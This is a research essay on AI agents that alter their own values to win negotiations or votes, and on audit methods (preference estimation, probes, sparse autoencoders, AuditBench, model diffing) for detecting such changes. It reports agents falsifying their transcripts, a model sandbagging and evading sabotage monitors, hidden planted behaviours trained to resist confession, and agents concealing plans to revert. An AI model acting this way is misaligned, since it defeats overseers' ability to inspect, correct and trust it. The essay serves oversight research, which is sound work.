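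The same investigation shows how unreliable this evidence can be. The agents had researched ways of falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. There was so much text that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not query the main model to find out what it would have done in other circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, according to a passage of the report that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. An overseer who wants to test whether X would have changed under another rule has to secure a working copy of X beforehand.

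Traces may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. Even so, it concluded that auditors will need methods beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

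## Why knowing an agent's present values is not enough

An agent that has changed its values to gain leverage really holds the values it reports, so auditors can detect the change only if they know what the agent valued before.

### A lie that becomes true

In a 2025 online discussion about whether AI agents could merge, one participant imagined agents A and B bargaining over a cake. A asks for more, falsely claiming that it becomes very angry without cake, and B wants proof. A then rebuilds itself so that the claim is true and lets B inspect the result. B sees that the claim is true and may conclude that A was always like this.

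The argument has four premises:

1. The bargain gives A more cake if A cares more about cake.
2. A can make itself care more.
3. By A's original values, the extra cake is worth more than the change costs.
4. B can see what A values now but not when A came to value it.

If all four hold, A gains by changing itself, and a correct inspection rewards the change. A reply in the same discussion concluded that the two sides can't base their bargain on reported values, or even on correctly observed present ones. They would have to find out what each side originally valued, perhaps from its training history.

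The first premise depends on the decision rule. The discussion was about mergers, in which two AIs hand their resources to a single new one. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs choosing between trading and merging to companies facing the same choice. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these costs, but the owners then have more trouble controlling the managers. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies. A later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, predicts that AIs will merge by combining their utility functions, and the standard way to combine them is a weighted sum.

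The lie about the cake benefits A if the merged AI maximises the plain sum of A's and B's utilities. Suppose each values a share of the cake at its square root. They then get half each. If A's utilities double, the merged AI maximises 2√x + √(1 − x), where x is A's share. The slope is zero where 2/√x = 1/√(1 − x), so A gets 0.8 of the cake. By A's old values, its utility rises from 0.707 to 0.894, a gain of 0.187.

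The Nash rule does not depend on scale, so the doubling would not increase A's share of the cake, and anger that made A more cautious would reduce that share.

The table gives A's share under the sum rule, depending on what the bargain goes by:

| Basis of the bargain | A is honest | A lies | A changes itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own word | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A's present values, read correctly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
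| A's earlier values, read correctly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Secure joint construction

The rebuilding in the cake story comes from an older proposal. A can send B its source code, but B has no reason to believe that A actually runs it. Tim Freeman suggested a way around this on the mailing list where Dai had raised the idea of merging, and it now goes by the name of secure joint construction. It takes three steps:

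1. A tells B which program it claims to run.
2. A and B build a new machine together, and both check that it runs that program.
3. A transfers everything it controls to the new machine and shuts down.

From then on, B deals with a machine it watched being built, so it no longer matters whether A told the truth about its old code.

Two agents, A and B, can also use the procedure to merge. They bargain over a joint program and then build a machine to run it. Each risks handing over its resources when the other doesn't. The joint program can remove that risk by specifying that if only A transfers its resources, the new machine behaves exactly as A would have, and likewise for B.

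A small model shows why neither side would then back out. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A trusted service builds one machine for each distinct program the players submit, and each player may let a machine move on its behalf. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if both players have handed over their moves and defects otherwise. If only one player holds back, the machine defects against it, leaving it worse off than if it had handed over its moves too.

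Nobody has built such a service for AI agents, and the early discussions openly assumed that the technology exists. With a neural network, B could watch A load a billion weights into a new machine and still not know what the resulting agent wants. The proof is fully informative only when the program contains a utility function that B can read.

Even then, the procedure establishes only what the new machine is. None of its three steps depends on whether A ever ran the program it named, so if A writes doubled utilities into that program, B will watch the construction of an agent that really has them.

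Not knowing an agent's history is a serious problem only when agents are choosing which deal to make. Two agents, A and B, that want to cooperate have to choose a deal and then make sure that neither cheats on it. To prevent cheating, B needs to know how A will behave from now on, which depends on A's present code. To choose the deal, B also needs to know A's history, because A may have acquired its present values in order to get a better deal.

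### Can B find out what A used to value?

One participant in the 2025 discussion thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another AI's real utility function by running simulations and using what it knows of that AI's history.

The participant who had told the cake story disagreed. If A and B are about equally intelligent, A can put as much intelligence into deceiving B as B can put into detecting the deception. B could look at how A behaved when it was less capable and worse at hiding things, but that evidence is ambiguous. If the early A asked for modest slices and the present A demands most of the cake, A's values may have changed, or A may always have wanted most of the cake and thought it wiser to seem modest while it was weak.

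The objection is strongest for two strangers of equal ability. An overseer often has advantages that B lacks. It may hold saved copies of the agent, which it can question thousands of times without the present agent's knowledge, and it may have access to the developer's files. However intelligent A is now, it can't alter a file that someone else secured last year. But if an early version was already hiding its values, it would also mislead whoever questioned it.

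*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) offers a way to think about this contest. Individuals in the model differ in what they want and in how sophisticated they are. Sophistication is costly, but in some encounters it lets an individual deceive less sophisticated opponents about its preferences. In the other encounters, both sides see each other's preferences. Under some further assumptions, a cooperative outcome lasts only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. An overseer might therefore succeed without winning the contest outright, if it makes deception cost more than it gains. However, the model covers agents that hide their present preferences, and an agent that has really changed its values has nothing to hide about its present ones.

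Another reply to the objection in the discussion was that AIs might develop a way to open their internals to each other, on condition that the other side does the same. Skill at deception would then stop mattering, because agents that could credibly give it up would choose to do so.

The reply compared this to the Cold War, when each side had some reason to tolerate the other's spies. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a summary of the economist's book on bargaining and deterrence, mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's paradox that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity. If one side's radar mistakes a flock of geese for missiles, its spies in the other country can report that no attack is under way.

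Mutual inspection would help agents that can't trust each other's claims. Without it, they have to use rules under which lying gains them nothing, and such rules often give worse results. In the earlier vote over P, Q and R, letting one randomly chosen member decide alone would make lying pointless, but the group's total would average 1.63, compared with 2.2 for Q.

The spy in Szilard's paradox reports only what the other side is doing now. Likewise, inspecting agents' internals shows only their present values, unless the agents also provide a reliable history of how they came to be as they are. The lottery is wasteful, but under it agents gain nothing by changing their values strategically, just as they gain nothing by lying about them.

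### When a change of values works as a commitment

Schelling's account of threats explains why being seen matters. In an example from the same summary, one driver parks across another's path, so only the other driver can still choose whether to collide. This works only if the other driver can see the parked car. An agent that has made itself unable to accept a small share puts its opponent in the same position.

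A small bargaining game shows how well others need to see an agent's values. B can offer A either a third or half of a resource, and both get nothing if A refuses. As before, a third is worth 0.577 to A and a half is worth 0.707, so the old A would accept either. A can change itself to reject anything less than half, which makes it 0.01 worse off by its old values.

If B can see A's values perfectly, A changes them, B offers half, and A ends up with 0.697. If B can't see them at all, A's change doesn't affect the offer. B expects the old A and offers a third, and a changed A would end up with nothing.

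Suppose B has an instrument that is right 99 times in 100. If B is certain that A has changed, it will treat a reading of "unchanged" as an error and offer half anyway. But then A could skip the change and save the 0.01, so B can't be certain that A has changed. If B is instead certain that A has stayed the same, it will treat a reading of "changed" as an error and offer a third, and A has no reason to change. If neither agent randomises, the only equilibrium is for A to stay the same and B to offer a third. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) proves that the same holds in a broad class of games, where even slight noise can destroy the value of a commitment.

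Overseers can't rely on that result, because van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that there is also an equilibrium in which the players randomise, and its outcome is close to the one under perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example, A changes itself about 97% of the time. When B reads "unchanged", it still offers half about 92% of the time, since the reading could be wrong and a mistaken low offer would leave it with nothing. A's average payoff is within 0.001 of what it gets when B observes perfectly.

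Bagwell's result also requires an opponent who considers whether to believe the instrument, which a committee that feeds readings straight into a formula doesn't do. If such a committee read X's values correctly 99% of the time and used X's old values otherwise, X's expected gain from lowering Q would be 0.396 instead of 0.4. Noise gives less protection when an automatic rule makes the decision.

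*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) asks which preferences survive in the long run. In its model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and play a game. Each acts on its own preferences, but the game's actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. Similarly, an agent that edits itself acts on its new values, but its old values determine whether the edit was worthwhile.

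When members never see each other's preferences, unusual preferences bring no strategic advantage, and a stable outcome has to be an equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs. When members always see them, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that the pair does as well as it could if both acted alike. Even a little visibility can upset an inefficient outcome. Suppose two members get 2 each if both use a new standard, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. With no visibility, a population can keep using the old standard indefinitely. But newcomers who occasionally recognise one another can do slightly better than everyone else by using the new standard in those meetings and the old one in all others.

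So visible preferences can help everybody, and an overseer that hid all agents' values from one another would lose that benefit. But the benefit comes from many rounds of selection in a large population. In a committee of eight that allocates one budget, members can commit without going through the long selection process that weeds out wasteful commitments.

### How a check on present values can backfire

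Without any inspection, a sensible B would ignore A's talk about anger, since any agent could say the same thing. A would get half the cake whether it lied, changed its values or did neither. An instrument that reads present values makes B willing to believe A's claims, which gives A an incentive to really change its values. A would gain 0.187 from the change, minus whatever it loses by changing.

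If B is more trusting, a check that catches enough lies leads A to change its values instead of lying about them. Suppose B believes any claim that the check doesn't expose, and an exposed liar gets the equal split. If the check exposes a lie with probability d, A gains (1 − d) × 0.187 on average by lying. A gains 0.187 − c by changing, where c is what A loses by making the change. Changing is the better choice whenever c is less than 0.187d. If c is 0.05, that happens once the check catches about 27% of lies. Improving the check further makes lying less attractive but doesn't reduce the gain from changing.

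An agent that changes its values for a negotiation can leave its overseer worse off than one that lies, because it takes the new values into other work that its owner approved it for. An agent that only lied still has its old values when it returns to that work.

One remedy is to keep opponents from seeing an agent's values. The Schelling summary notes that someone who bribes a voter may have to pay based on who wins the election rather than how the voter voted. A secret ballot has this effect because voters can't prove how they voted, so they can't sell their votes. Likewise, an overseer could inspect both sides of a negotiation and share none of what it finds with either side. The old A in the bargaining game could not then show B that it had changed. This remedy doesn't help when the decision rule takes agents' values as input, as in a vote by summed scores. In that case, the overseer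 has to use the values from before the change.

Inspection also rewards agents for having values that are easy to read, whatever those values are. In a related example from *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it apparently could not merge with an AI that doesn't allow this. If merging brings large advantages, the first AI is under pressure to drop a value that its developers consider a safeguard. Participants in the 2025 discussion expected similar pressure on any agent with complicated goals, including people, who might simplify what they want to join a coalition before they understood what they were giving up. The more hopeful participants answered that hardly any agent wants its goals simplified, so agents share an interest in agreeing not to compete this way.

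### Choosing the baseline

If earlier values count, somebody has to decide how far back to look. Suppose A's developer released it with ordinary preferences about cake. Over six months of negotiating for its owner, its utilities from cake grew to 1.5 times their original size. Then the committee announced that it would maximise the sum of utilities, and within a day A's utilities from cake had reached twice their original size. A's share has risen from 50% to 80% since release, but only from 69% to 80% since the day of the announcement.

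The announcement date has the advantage of capturing the complete agent, with its memory, its instructions and whatever it learned on the job, and the six months of growth may be innocent. But an agent or owner that expects the announcement can change the agent's values a week earlier, so that the new values count as original. The overseer can reduce this risk by choosing a date that has already passed, if someone kept a copy of the agent from that day.

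The released model is harder to manipulate, because its developer fixed it before this agent existed, but it may be the wrong baseline. The language model behind SKAI, the Kazakh fund's voting director, would have no particular view about the fund's priorities without the fund's documents and rules, so almost everything SKAI values as a director would look like a change.

An earlier baseline is the base model, the network after it has learned to predict text but before its developer trains it to act as an assistant. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it will write as someone who adores cake after the opening of a glutton's diary but not after the opening of a diet book. The person asking can therefore get almost any baseline they want by choosing the opening text.

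A reasonable default starting point is the last version saved before the agent or its owner could have expected the decision rule. If the committee has always used the same rule, that version is the released model plus the instructions and documents its owner first gave it. The owner may have chosen these with the rule in mind, which would hurt the other members as much as if the agent had changed its own values. An overseer should therefore read them before accepting them as part of the starting point.

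An old baseline also becomes outdated, and a director that has served for five years should not have to vote as if it had learned nothing. The overseer can reduce this problem by giving the old version today's documents and asking it to score the options again. If Q has turned out to be a bad project, the old X will lower its score too, and only the remaining difference between the two versions' scores needs an explanation.

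The overseer must also announce the baseline rule in advance and stick to it, because giving in becomes tempting once an agent has changed its values. An equal split of the cake produces a total of 2.12 by the values A and B hold after A's change, while the 80:20 split produces 2.24. A committee that wants to satisfy its present members as fully as possible therefore has a reason to make an exception and accept the change, and if A can predict that, it will change its values.

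### Agents that never had settled values

All of this assumes that the earlier version had definite values. Suppose instead that the old X, asked about Q in many different wordings, gave it scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Q wins the vote whenever X scores it above 0.1, so Q would have won at any score in this baseline range. If X now scores Q at 0, Q loses because of the change, and the overseer can conclude this without knowing which score, if any, reflected X's true values.

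If the old scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the case is less clear. The old X would have made P win about one time in eight, and the new X does so every time. But the old X sometimes gave a score of 0 too, so X has gained leverage only by settling on the most useful of the answers it already had. We can still use the leverage test to compare how often each version makes P win, but we can't express the gain as a single number, because the old X had no single utility function with which to score the outcomes.

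For such an agent, the overseer may do better to use a baseline from outside the agent. An agent on a committee usually acts for someone, and the written mandate from that person or organisation can supply the values that the agent lacks. If the mandate doesn't cover the question either, the committee could count only X's first choice and ignore how strongly X prefers it. X could then no longer gain by lowering Q from 0.6 to 0, but the committee would also lose the information that allowed Q to win as the option most members could accept.

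## Finding out what an agent values now

To compare an agent's old and new values, an overseer has to measure both. Neither set is written down as a utility function, so the overseer usually starts by giving the agent many decisions and looking for a utility function that would explain its choices.

### Estimating a utility function from choices

The simplest procedure offers the agent two options at a time, over and over. The Bradley–Terry model then gives each option i a score θᵢ and assumes that

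probability of choosing i over j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

If two options have equal scores, the agent picks each half the time. With a gap of 1 it picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. The estimated scores are those that make the observed choices most probable.

These gaps measure how reliably an agent chooses, which can differ from how much it cares. An agent offered $10 or $11 will take the $11 nearly every time, so the gap will be large even though the two options are worth almost the same to it. Since leverage depends on how much the agent cares, an overseer also has to ask the agent about gambles.

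Economic games allow more detailed estimates of an agent's values. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play three of them. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that choice before making the same decision. In the trust game, a player can hand over money that then grows, and the recipient either returns some or keeps it all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and the other accepts it or leaves both with very little. The researchers varied the payoffs and asked GPT-4o what it expected the other player to do.

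They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Leaving out one term, for how much an agent cares about what would happen if everyone acted as it does, the function is

utility = own payoff − α × (the other player's lead) − β × (own lead).

GPT-4o's estimated guilt (β) was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people who had played the same games, and its estimated envy (α) was 0.04, compared with 0.16. When an agent that is ahead gives the other player one point, it loses a point but its lead shrinks by two. So an agent with guilt above 0.5 would rather give points away until the players are level.

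That description may credit the model with too much. As first mover in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated at least 94% of the time whatever the payoffs, while people cooperated between 18% and 43% of the time, depending on the payoffs. A fixed rule of cooperating whenever possible would produce much the same choices. Lu and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as a summary of the model's behaviour and do not claim to have recovered its true preferences. The difference matters when the stakes change, because an agent following a fixed rule would not respond as a utility function predicts. Chen, Hansen and Lu argue in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that such a profile is useful only if it also predicts choices outside the games that produced it.

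### When choices justify the word "utility"

A computer can fit scores to any set of choices, including random ones. For the scores to represent a utility function over gambles, the choices have to meet four conditions, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) takes from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R.
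- *Continuity*: it values any middling outcome the same as some gamble between a better and a worse one.
- *Independence*: its preference between two gambles depends only on the parts in which they differ.

The first two are enough to rank a finite list of options. All four must hold before an overseer can say that X values option Q at 0.6, because that number describes X's choices among gambles. Other kinds of data have their own tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Afriat's 1967 proof that a finite set of purchases made under different budgets fits some concave utility function exactly when the choices contain no cycles of a certain kind.

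Current models rank options fairly consistently. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, where 1 means no cycles, and every model consistently preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between tasks and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones.

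Models' answers to moral questions are less consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of moral dilemmas each. A model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in only 36 of the 60 cases, and no model's choices did so in all twelve of its sets.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) offers an explanation for such cycles. The researchers asked seven open-weight models to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Even after controlling for wording and the order of the options, the researchers found more cycles than random errors around one ranking would explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers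 better, as if the model used one of them for each answer. The number of rankings needed varied widely. Predicting Gemma 4 31B's answers took only one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for judging jokes.

If an agent's answers come from a mixture of rankings, it could gain leverage just by answering from the most useful ranking more often. An overseer who estimates a single utility function would see this as a change in the strength of the agent's preferences.

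The models are also least consistent in the strength of their preferences. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse, which should not affect the odds between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no effect, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The order of their preferences stayed fairly stable, but the strength changed. An overseer looking for leverage therefore has to rely on strength, the less stable part of the measurement.

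### Stated values and actual behaviour

A model's account of its values is an even weaker guide to what it will do. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) gave four models situations where somebody wanted advice. The models first indicated which of ten values, such as security or benevolence, the advice should encourage, and then wrote the advice. Another model judged which values the advice actually promoted. Agreement between the indicated and promoted values was 0.40 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels would score about 0.30. Asking the models to reason before they answered lowered agreement in three of the four. Some of the gap may be measurement error, because the judging model agreed only moderately well with human readers.

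Choices between listed outcomes can also fail to predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated what seven models preferred among outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities. The estimates predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then told the models that if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Blind judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Judges preferred work done after a simple appeal to try hard 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work.

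This gap matters less for a committee vote, because voting, like answering a questionnaire, means choosing among listed options. In a long negotiation, an agent also has to decide what to mention, when to concede and how hard to push, and a questionnaire may not predict any of these decisions.

Wang and colleagues narrowed the gap by making models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, a tendency few models would be likely to report. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, also include preferences measured this way for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. According to Wang and colleagues, the system cards cover only five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. None of these dimensions measures how much risk a model would take in a bargain or how much it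 minds a second-best option.

### Tests that the agent recognises

All of these measurements could mislead if the agent knows it is taking a test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses the problem as a game. An overseer wants to give a task to an agent that may or may not share her aims. An agent that doesn't share them gains R if it gets the task and misbehaves, loses 1 if it gets the task and behaves well, and gets 0 if it doesn't get the task.

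The overseer can first run practice versions of the task. An untrustworthy agent that can tell practice from the real task behaves well in practice, gets the job, and then misbehaves. A trustworthy agent also behaves well in practice, so the overseer can't tell the two apart.

The paper's solution is to make practice and the real task look identical and to erase the agent's memory between runs. The agent then can't behave well only in practice. It has to choose one probability p of behaving well that applies to every run, including the real one. Suppose R is 1 and the overseer hires only agents that behave well in all practice runs. With one practice run, the untrustworthy agent gets the job with probability p, and the job is then worth (1 − p) − p to it. Its expected payoff is

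p(1 − 2p),

which is largest at p = 1/4. The agent therefore fails the test three times out of four. With ten practice runs its best choice is p = 0.45, and it passes all ten less than once in 2,500 attempts.

The overseer can make this screening as accurate as she likes by running more tests. It also works when the agent gets some clues about whether a run is real, as long as she commits in advance to the number of tests and how she will use the results. If she can commit, she could instead leave the agent's memory intact and randomize the number of tests. Testing an agent that remembers is useless without commitment, because the random scheme sometimes requires her to hire an agent blindly, and she would back out.

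A language model's memory is easy to erase, because the model starts each conversation fresh unless somebody gives it notes. If an agent's values are stored partly in a memory file, auditors need to restore the same version of that file before every run, because deleting it would delete some of the values they are testing. Disguising the test is harder, because a committee member with web access can check whether the projects exist and whether anyone has written about the meeting.

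Chen, Hansen and Lu suggest varying the payoffs and descriptions of games so widely that an agent can't learn to recognise them. They would also suspect an agent that plays fair whatever the payoffs, since it may have recognised the test. But GPT-4o's ordinary play fits this pattern, so treating it as a warning sign would raise false alarms.

### Reading and altering a network's internal activity

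An overseer with access to an agent's weights can look for evidence of its values beyond what the agent discloses. As the agent's network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations, which interpretability methods read or change.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that takes activations as input. To build one for X, a researcher could record activations while X considers projects it is known to like or dislike, and train the probe to tell the two apart. The probe could then estimate X's attitude to a new project before X answers. Probes need labelled examples of whatever they are meant to detect. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it to decide.

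A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents, such as legal language or praise, from the text that activates it. They don't need to know beforehand what to look for, but they have to interpret long lists of features and decide which ones matter. A simpler tool, the *logit lens*, translates activations from a middle layer into words as if they came from the last layer. This can reveal words that rank high partway through the network but not in its final output.

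*Steering* changes a model's activations. Researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then add the difference to its activations while it answers a new question. Steering toward honesty may lead a model to reveal something it has been hiding, but it may also lead the model to confess to things that aren't true.

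An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. An investigator can ask it what the activations at a particular word represent. Like any language model, it can give wrong answers.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, the most systematic comparison of these tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models and measured how often an automated investigator found them. The behaviours include flattering users, deferring to them even when they are wrong, secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

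The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of discouraging confession. In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learned from 40,000 documents that described the behaviour. Many of the models then readily confessed when asked, so the researchers collected questions that had produced confessions and trained the models to answer them without revealing the behaviour. The milder version used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one also penalised confessions.

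The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
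| Writing the user's turn, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tests. One has the model continue raw text outside the chat format (text completion), another has it write what a user might say next, and the third supplies the first words of its answer (prefilling). Without help, the investigator made little use of these tools, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The tools worked much better when a second model generated many varied prompts for them.

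Internal tools helped only on models with document training and mild concealment training, where the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with transcript training and mild concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with strong concealment training, the tools did worse than plain chat, by 3.5 points after document training and 3.8 points after transcript training. Activation oracles and a form of steering that used activations recorded during confessions did best. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. The benchmark did not include probes.

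The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models with document training and mild concealment, but only 22.2% on models with transcript training and strong concealment. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some of the failures came from how the investigator used its tools. In one group of models, a sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, which were directly relevant to a model that faked solutions to coding problems, but the investigator never worked out what they meant. Steering models toward honesty misled the investigator by making them admit to faults they didn't have. The tools did help in some cases. The investigator identified one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat,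 8 with the autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle.

These models are poor stand-ins for today's frontier systems. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, and newer models are far more capable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is also far better at evading monitoring. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of a network. Values that develop gradually over months of work may leave no such trace. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small by current standards, and a stronger model might use the same tools better. The 58.0% is therefore useful for comparing tools, but not for estimating how often an audit of a frontier model would succeed.

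Human auditors had done better in an earlier experiment. Marks and co-authors (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams succeeded. The experiment covered only one model, and a human team can't repeat such an audit once it knows the answer, which is why AuditBench uses an automated investigator.

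### Getting the agent to tell

Training can also make a model more willing to admit what it is doing. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave the model long tasks with a second objective, such as booking only one airline's flights despite the cost, and told it to keep that objective secret.

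When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed objectives and no false confessions. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. The fine-tuning did not stop it from pursuing the objectives.

The secret objectives were written instructions, so the result is most relevant to values stored in an agent's instructions or memory files. It provides no evidence that a model can report values trained into its weights. An overseer should fine-tune a copy of the agent rather than the agent that will take part, since fine-tuning could change the agent's values.

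A recent method avoids questioning the agent. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a small model a hidden intention to harm users, told it to act helpfully, and removed suspicious-looking answers. A base model then calculated how probable the remaining answers would be from an assistant with that intention and from an ordinary one. With 30 answers from each source, it ranked the secretly harmful source higher 94% of the time. GPT-4.1, asked directly which source was which, did no better than chance. The method works only if the auditor has already thought of the right hypothesis, and so far it has been shown only on 7-billion-parameter models.

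### Would these methods find a change in strength?

None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours is just a change in how strongly a model prefers something, and the investigator's task is poorly suited to finding such a change because the investigator has to describe a behaviour in words. The description "X likes P best and R least" was true before X changed its values to win the vote, and it is still true if X has only lowered its value for Q from 0.6 to 0.05. The investigator also did best on behaviours that show up in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, while X's change affects only decisions in which it has to trade Q against something else.

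One well-chosen question would reveal the change. If X must choose between Q for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of P and a 70% chance of R, the old X takes Q and the new X takes the gamble. Smaller changes take more questions to detect. Suppose A's exponent in the division example rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which increases its share from 44.4% to 47.4%. The guaranteed amount that A would accept instead of an even chance of the whole unit rises only from 0.42 to 0.46. If this raises the probability that A answers yes to some question from 50% to 60%, the overseer needs about 390 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

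Collecting a few hundred answers is inexpensive, but wording and irrelevant options can change the measured strength of a preference, perhaps by more than the change the overseer is looking for. Buchanan and Foster removed one such distortion by asking every question twice, with the options in opposite order, and averaging the results. An overseer can do the same, and can ask both versions of an agent identical questions so that distortions affecting both equally cancel out.

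In the same study, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model toward several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices afterwards matched those levels closely. So tests based on choices can detect a change in the strength of a preference alone, when the tester knows which preference to measure. An overseer usually knows this, because the decision rule determines which changes would bring leverage. Under the Nash rule, the overseer should measure attitudes to risk and to failed talks. In a summed-score vote, it should measure how much each member dislikes the strongest rivals to its favourite option.

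An agent that has really changed its values has no reason to hide the new ones, but it may hide a plan to change back after the vote. Such a plan is much more like the concealed behaviours in AuditBench than the new values are. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some planted behaviours can escape every efficient inspection of a finished model. An audit that finds no such plan is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

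## Comparing an agent with its earlier version

An overseer who has kept an earlier copy of an agent can compare the current agent with that copy, a method researchers call model diffing when applied to neural networks. This is easier than working out what the agent wants, because most of a network stays the same from one version to the next and the overseer can ignore whatever the two versions share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to software review, in which programmers read the lines that changed since the last version instead of rereading the whole program.

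Comparing versions can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering to users, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have flagged this before the release. Anthropic has used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how its ability to recognise tests developed during training.

### Differences in answers

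The most direct comparison gives both versions the same choices. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the chance of a yes, an overseer who sees only answers needs hundreds from each version, but one who can see the model's probabilities needs far fewer. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If p is the chance of yes and the only other answer is no, the gap between their logits is

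ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at 50% and 0.41 at 60%. One run of each version gives both numbers. The overseer still has to try many wordings, and most of the saving is lost if the model reasons at length before it answers, because the reasoning differs from run to run.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use logits to look for changes without choosing any questions. Their method has three steps:

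1. Run both versions on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each position, find the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the old version and the new one.
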